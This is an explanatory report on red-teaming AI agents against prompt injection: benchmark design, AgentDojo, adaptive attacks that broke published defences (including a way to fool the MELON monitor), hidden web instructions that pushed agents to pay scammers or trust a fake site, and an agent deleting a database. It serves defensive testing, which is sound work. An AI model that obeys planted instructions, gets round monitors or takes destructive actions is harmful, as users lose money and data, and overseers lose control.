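The retailer's map now contains claims that nobody has checked, such as that a hostile review can't cause a refund and that the stock agent can't leak a customer's address. Testers attack the system while it does its normal work, looking for cases where such claims are false.

### From the map to a test

1. Choose the attacker's goals from the assets on the map, and word each one so that ordinary software can check it, such as "the system refunds an order that belongs to somebody else". At least one goal should be polite and cheap, because Perez and Ribeiro's harmless phrase got through more often than their violent one.
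2. Fix what the attacker may write, what they know and how often they may try. One attacker might control a single review of up to 300 words and know which model the retailer rents.
3. Run a real task alongside each attack. A customer asks whether a bench can stay outside in winter, and the hostile review is among the texts the assistant retrieves.
4. Record whether the attacker reached the goal and whether the customer got a correct answer.
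5. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the sources.

Each run has one of four outcomes.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's task completed | The system works | Nobody notices the harm |
| Customer's task not completed | The attack, or the defence, has blocked the service | The customer complains, and staff may investigate |

Combining three goals, two places to plant text and 20 customer tasks gives 120 cases. The retailer should run them on a copy of its systems, with invented customers and no route to the internet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents reached real companies through connections that were supposed to be closed.

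### How AgentDojo works

The standard example of this kind of test is a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

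Later versions have over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible elsewhere. The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly write and where the agent will look during the task.

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account for changes. Some other benchmarks have a language model judge the result, but text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

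AgentDojo reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. Papers define these measures differently. AgentDojo counts a task as completed under attack only if the attack had no side effects, while some later papers count it even if the attacker also succeeded.

Small details of what the attacker knows can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. A generic injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases, but in only 23.7% when it addressed the model as Claude. A tester who guesses the wrong name could mistake the lower success rate for a good defence.

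He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores in *PIPETTE*. They ran each of five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases, using open-weight models with no added defence.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 33% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 25% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 79% | 18% |

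Llama's low attack success rate may only reflect its weakness at ordinary tasks, as Gemma's may have done in Cisco's tests.

An AgentDojo score can't replace the retailer's own test. In the original version, a simple defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5% by having the model choose its tools before it read any outside text. This worked partly because many of the tasks only involve reading, while the attacks need to send or change something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The same is true whenever the retailer's assistant handles a refund.

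A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and, according to *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. These instructions make the test harder for defences that ignore every instruction in a document. The retailer's assistant, for example, needs to follow a returns page that tells it to ask for a photograph.

### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks but is designed for researchers to add new ones. It warns that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a given attack and little else. A developer can do this accidentally by training a model on examples that resemble the ready-made attacks. The score then shows how well the model recognises those examples, but a real attacker who fails will try something different.

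A fixed list is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. The retailer can rerun its 120 cases after each change, but it also needs someone to write new attacks against the current system.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

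The automated attacks all ran a loop that proposed a text, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write new ones. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new versions, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and the loop could query the target up to 800 times. The reinforcement learning attack also updated the attacking model's weights based on what worked. A third attack used gradients, as the suffix search on open models did.

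| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Prompting | RPO | Gradient | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
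| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Secret check | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, to remind the model what it is meant to do. The search defeated this defense by presenting the attacker's task as a step required by the user's request. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request for a summary in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Once the attacker knew this, the search found text that told the model to behave normally if it was writing a summary.

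These rates depend on the model. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the others, but the search still succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack had succeeded against it in 0% of cases, with or without a defence, so someone who ran only that attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people's attempts with one run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

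The paper concludes that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that it is robust. It recommends testing with adaptive attackers that have plenty of computing power, and with human testers who know how the defence works. It also warns that models used as judges make mistakes.

The attackers in these tests had information that many real attackers lack. The search against the filters used the detector's confidence score, and participants in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who plants a review on the retailer's website can't see any of this, but they could practice on their own copy of a public model and a public filter, so the retailer shouldn't rely on that limitation.

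Nasr and colleagues excluded designs such as CaMeL, which fix the plan before reading outside text, from the study because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note, though, that such designs suit fewer tasks.

### The case for layers

Supporters of layered defence accept most of these results but draw a different conclusion. Writing in SC Media, an author from the security company Sophos assumes, like OWASP, that attackers will get past the model. The author recommends controls outside it, including keeping credentials hidden from the agent. The author calls CaMeL promising but says no mainstream agent software has adopted it, so companies need other controls now.

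A weaker defence can also be worth having because many attackers won't send 800 queries to one target. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited but useful, since filters block some unsophisticated attacks.

The argument for layered defences is strongest when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks, and an attacker who adapts will look for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters did not stop their attacks, and a survey by Ling and colleagues found that current defences combine poorly. A refund tool that can pay only the original card is a better second layer than another filter, because no wording of a review can make it pay a different card.

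The retailer can test such a layer with little effort by bypassing the model. A tester writes the worst tool calls they can think of, such as a refund on a stranger's order, and sends them to the refund system with the agent's credentials. If the system rejects all of them, protection against those calls doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

### When finding more attacks trained a weaker defence

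Developers often retrain a model on the attacks their testers find. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that retraining on more successful attacks doesn't always produce a stronger model.

In one study, researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of attacks, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

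He and colleagues think that the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools had rewards meant to encourage variety, but a tool can earn them by rewording the same trick. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of the same trick may learn to resist only that trick.

PIPETTE, their own system, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attack tool a bonus for new ones:

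bonus = (1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − how well known techniques explain it).

With the same reinforcement learning method, a model trained on PIPETTE's attacks had a worst case of 20%. PIPETTE also found the most attacks, 8,299, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the collections differed in other ways and nobody has checked the model's variety scores against human judgement.

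The full system also changes how the agent is trained. It cut the average success rate of fixed attacks to below 0.5% on three models and 2.2% on GPT-OSS-20B, with little loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks. Attackers who could adapt over about 250 attempts succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested this way.

Those attackers were fairly weak, since a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote their attacks. They broke an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign in at most 12.5% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues broke a 70-billion-parameter version in 96%. The tasks and models differ, but a gap this large is a reason to test PIPETTE against a stronger attacker before relying on it.

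### Is 19 out of 40 really worse than 11 out of 40?

The two percentages for Qwen3-4B correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked cases out of 40. If the two sets of cases were independent samples, the difference divided by its standard error would be

z = (0.475 − 0.275) / √(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 1.9.

The usual threshold is 1.96. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive.

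But the samples aren't independent, because both models faced the same 40 cases. A paired test is more appropriate, and it ignores the cases where the attack succeeded against both models or neither. Let b be the number of cases where the attack succeeded against only the PISmith-trained model, and c the number where it succeeded against only the other model. The totals give b − c = 8. If the models were equally robust, each of these b + c cases would be equally likely to count toward b or c.

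| c | b | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equally robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 13 | 9.6% |
| 11 | 19 | 20% |

Totals alone don't show whether the evidence is strong or weak, so testers should publish the result of each case. Stanford AIMS Lab has a table of such results for AgentDojo, covering 29 models and 1,081 items, though about a quarter of the results are missing.

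The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups that He and colleagues tried, but the differences in the other set-ups were only one or two cases. They chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are higher than they would be on typical cases. No test on these 40 cases can account for luck in training. Doing so would require training each model several times.

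### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

The earlier figure of 76% for 100 attempts on Anthropic's browser agent comes from a general formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
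| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest in which participants made more than two million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 3% of the attempts worked, but participants succeeded against every agent.

Repeated attempts are not independent when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a task at random and makes 100 attempts on it still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who knows which task is weak succeeds on the first attempt. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that the remaining cases were harder.

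Sending the same text again may not improve the chance of success, because some systems are set to give nearly the same answer each time. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones.

Attacks on different systems aren't independent either. NIST reports that some families of attacks in a public competition worked across many models and scenarios, and that attacks that beat a robust model were particularly likely to beat weaker ones. An attacker can therefore develop a text against one company's agent and use it in the first attempt on the retailer's agent.

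The retailer should report its own test results at several limits, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts per case, instead of relying on the formula. At 100 attempts, its 120 cases need up to 12,000 runs. If that costs too much, the retailer can allow up to 100 attempts for each refund case and ten for each of the others.

### Signs of a bad test

A vendor may say that its product survived thousands of attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* advises buyers to ask how many different techniques those attacks used. They should also ask whether anyone changed the attacks after seeing the defence. If nobody did, the result is little evidence of how the product would hold up against a determined attacker, as GPT-5 Mini's score of 0% on the fixed attack showed.

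A result without a measure of usefulness is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that does nothing never follows an attacker's instructions. In one of He and colleagues' tests, the PromptGuard filter reduced an attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.24%, but the agent completed 16% of users' tasks under that attack, half as many as with no defence. The retailer's agent could similarly fail most customers whenever someone posts a hostile review.

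A test with one attempt per task misses attacks that need a few revisions. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

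## Deciding what to fix first: attacks seen outside the laboratory

The retailer's tests will probably find more weaknesses than a small company can fix in a month. The tests show which attacks could work, but the order of repairs also depends on which attacks criminals use. Public evidence about that comes from security advisories, incident databases, web scans, and servers set up as traps.

### What a count of advisories measures

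A security advisory is a project's public notice that describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026, covers 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The table lists the five projects with the most advisories, according to Help Net Security.

| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
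| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

n8n accounts for nearly half of Help Net Security's 118 advisories. The two coding agents in the table account for only 33, although Help Net Security calls coding agents the epicentre of the problem.

That doesn't make n8n the most dangerous of the five. An advisory appears only if somebody looks for a flaw, finds one and persuades the project to publish it, so a popular project that welcomes reports can easily collect more advisories than a neglected one with worse code. Older projects have also had more time to collect them. n8n came out in 2019 and Claude Code in 2025, so if the counts cover each project's whole life, n8n has averaged about eight advisories a year and Claude Code about 16. An advisory also doesn't show that any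 criminal has used the flaw.

Advisories are more useful for checking a particular installation than for comparing products, but even checking one installation is hard when the software changes quickly. Seven of the projects release updates at least daily, and one, trycua/cua, averaged a release every eight hours. An operator who pinned its version and reviewed every update would review about 90 a month.

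### The incident record and the practitioners' vote

For its 2026 list of risks to language model applications, OWASP compared its members' vote with a record of real incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

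Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection came first on OWASP's list but would have missed the top ten if the ranking had counted only incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals attempted injection, or if people filed injection incidents under other categories. For example, if a hostile email makes an assistant leak a customer list, the incident report may mention the leak but not the email. Counts of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations, but companies rarely publish them.

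By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation low, but it appears often in the incident record, partly because a model's wrong answer can now feed directly into another program. Most of these cases don't require an attacker. Practitioners' votes match the incident record much more closely on leaks of sensitive information and on excessive agency.

### Google's search of the public web

A web scan can count attempts directly, before any defence has stopped them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Software first looked for common injection phrases, and many of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

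Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners hid jokes that changed an assistant's tone, or asked it to add useful context to its summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages were designed to steal data, and several to make an agent delete the user's files. Most of the malicious pages looked like experiments or pranks by individuals. Google saw no significant use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

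Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't give the size of each snapshot, and if the archive had grown from 2 billion to 2.64 billion pages, the count could have risen 32% without attacks becoming more common. The figure is reasonable evidence that attackers are interested, but a weak measure of how fast the danger is growing.

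The scan may also understate attackers' skill, because it searched for familiar phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Yin and colleagues found that such blunt commands were the most likely to drop out before reaching the model. A persuasive product description with no suspicious phrase could work better and escape the search. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and no web archive contains private email, the route that EchoLeak used.

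Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, also found no sophisticated coordinated campaign. But it did find the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

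### Pages that ask an agent to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. One used a website that imitated the documentation for a Python package. The attackers filled the site with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the package would find it. They used hidden text and metadata meant for search engines to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The visible page included a similar offer for human developers.

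Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those four are 15% of the models tested, but Zscaler chose which models to test, and few companies give a coding agent an unlimited budget.

The other campaign used a fake site for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 treated the fake as genuine when given the page alongside other sources but without the real site's address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the page. No model did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. An operator whose agent deals with a few known companies can add a similar check with little effort by giving the agent their correct addresses.

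Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", although it did not confirm that any deployed agent had paid the scammers. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have used the wallet in earlier scams.

Secondhand records of an incident can omit such distinctions. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. Any count based on records like this one repeats the mistake, so an operator should check the original report before changing its plans because of an alarming entry.

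### GreyNoise's traps

A honeypot is a server that imitates a vulnerable one so that its owner can watch who attacks it. GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet attackers, ran honeypots that looked like Ollama servers, which SentinelLABS had found exposed in large numbers. The honeypots recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. Whoever used them tried more than 73 model endpoints, apparently looking for misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to paid services. Most of the messages were harmless, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, and were probably meant to find out which model would answer. GreyNoise attributes this to a professional attacker building a list of targets, because both addresses had long been used to exploit other software.

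A separate campaign tried to make servers connect to outside addresses. The attacks came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them carried the same technical fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind the campaign, so "attack sessions" includes traffic from people who may have meant no harm.

These figures show that strangers look for open endpoints on a large scale, but not how many they find or exploit. The figures also can't be compared with those from Google, because a trap that imitates a model server attracts people who want model servers and would never record a hostile review on a furniture site.

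In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using customers' stolen keys to make harmful content with its AI services. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* treats GreyNoise's later report as the first public confirmation of its kind, which is doubtful given that lawsuit.

### Real attempts, few confirmed victims

OWASP's June report suggests that prompt injection is no longer mostly something researchers demonstrate. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category of agent risk to a published vulnerability, a vendor's advisory or a breach. It connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories. People who still see injection as mostly a research demonstration can point to Google's crude examples, the low count in OWASP's incident record, and EchoLeak, where Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

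OWASP counts a category as covered even if it has only one advisory and no victims, so wide coverage doesn't mean that attacks in every category are common. Some of the best-documented damage also had little to do with injection. The Replit agent deleted a database with no attacker involved, postmark-mcp copied emails through a malicious update, and the LiteLLM attack relied on stolen credentials.

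There is evidence that attackers now plant injections on real websites, and the Ox Security survey also found injections in published tools. Few losses have been publicly confirmed. Some must go unnoticed, because a hijacked agent's log can look normal, but nobody knows how many.

None of these sources provides a rate, and most come from organisations with something to sell.

| Evidence | What would turn it into a rate | Publisher's interest |
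|---|---|---|
| OWASP's advisory counts | The effort researchers spent on each project | Non-profit, with security companies among its sponsors |
| OWASP's incident record | The number of deployments, and the share of incidents that people report | The same |
| Google's web scan | Malicious pages found and total pages scanned | Sells AI models and security services |
| Zscaler's campaigns | Agents that visited the pages, and how many paid | Sells protection against such pages |
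| GreyNoise's traps | The number of traps, and of real servers that received the same probes | Sells data on attackers |

A finding can be true even if the company reporting it has a commercial interest. The claims that help sales least deserve the most trust, such as Google's view that the attacks were crude and Zscaler's finding that 22 of 26 models didn't pay.

Researchers' priorities don't closely match this record of attacks. Prompt injection and hijacked tools dominate the papers that Ling and colleagues reviewed, while people outside the laboratory have also lost data to stolen keys, bad packages and excessive permissions. The mismatch is partly reasonable, because ordinary security research already covers credential theft, and researchers should study attacks before criminals use them. SQL injection attacks peaked long after the technique was discovered, so a low count of prompt injections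 in 2026 is weak evidence that they will be rare in 2030.

### A rule for ordering repairs

The retailer can score each repair by how much loss it prevents for its cost:

score = n × L / C.

Here n is the number of incidents expected in a year, L is the loss the repair would prevent in each incident, and C is the cost of the repair. A score of 2 means the repair saves twice its cost in the first year.

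The three terms differ in how hard they are to estimate. C is mostly staff time. L depends on what the assistant is authorized to do, which the retailer can check in its own permission settings. The retailer can estimate n only from the public record. A sensible approach is to give the highest estimates to attacks with confirmed victims, lower ones to attacks that people have only attempted, and the lowest to those seen only in research.

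The table assumes the retailer has made none of these repairs. All values of n are guesses. Staff time costs £30 an hour, and the £67,000 saving comes from the earlier estimate for a stolen back-office token.

| Weakness and repair | Evidence outside the laboratory | n | L | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint key has no limit; add a cap | Stolen keys in use; mass probing of endpoints | 0.1 | £1,500 | £30 | 5.0 |
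| Wrong answers about warranties; use only staff-written pages | Frequent in OWASP's incident record | 24 | £40 | £300 | 3.2 |
| Back-office token in the code container; remove it | Malicious packages that real users installed | 0.02 | £67,000 | £600 | 2.2 |
| Planted email redirects refunds; pay only the original card | Real injection attempts, few known victims | 0.05 | £3,600 | £450 | 0.4 |
| Instructions hidden in photographs; use a separate model with no tools | Mostly demonstrations | 0.01 | £3,600 | £1,200 | 0.03 |

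Capping the key comes first because it takes an hour, although the loss involved is fairly small. A stolen token would cost the most by far, but the retailer expects a theft only once in 50 years.

That guess could easily be wrong. If the theft is likely once in 20 years, the score for removing the token rises to 5.6, which moves that fix from third place to first. It takes the lead at about once in 22 years. A furniture shop could not determine from public data whether its true risk is once in 50 years or once in 20.

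Despite the uncertainty, the retailer needn't settle which of the top three repairs comes first. Together they cost £930, or 31 hours of work, so it can finish all of them within a week or two. The photograph repair stays last even if the guess for n is ten times too low.

The refund repair is harder to rank. If the retailer counts only planted emails, n would have to be more than five times higher for the repair to rank above the token. That would take about 19 months if attempts on the retailer grew by 32% every three months, the rate Google measured for the web. But narrowing the refund tool also stops customers who talk the assistant into paying an account of their choice. Six such cases a year at £180 each would raise the score to 2.8 and put the repair in third place immediately. The retailer should therefore add up every attack that a repair prevents before comparing scores, which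 favours limiting the assistant's authority rather than filtering one kind of text.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to this emphasis on limits. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also makes it less able to find and fix its own security gaps, and that fast feedback about failures would help more than extra approval steps. This may be a fair concern for coding agents, which need broad access to be useful. It hardly applies to a refund tool, because the assistant is just as useful when it can send refunds only to the card that bought the bench.

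The retailer can also replace some of its guesses with its own data, because it knows how many items it has checked. Suppose staff search 3,000 customer reviews for planted instructions and find none. If those reviews are typical, the true share containing such instructions is probably below 0.1% (roughly 3 divided by the number checked), at least for instructions that the search would recognise. Repeating the search every few months would show whether attackers have started to target the retailer.
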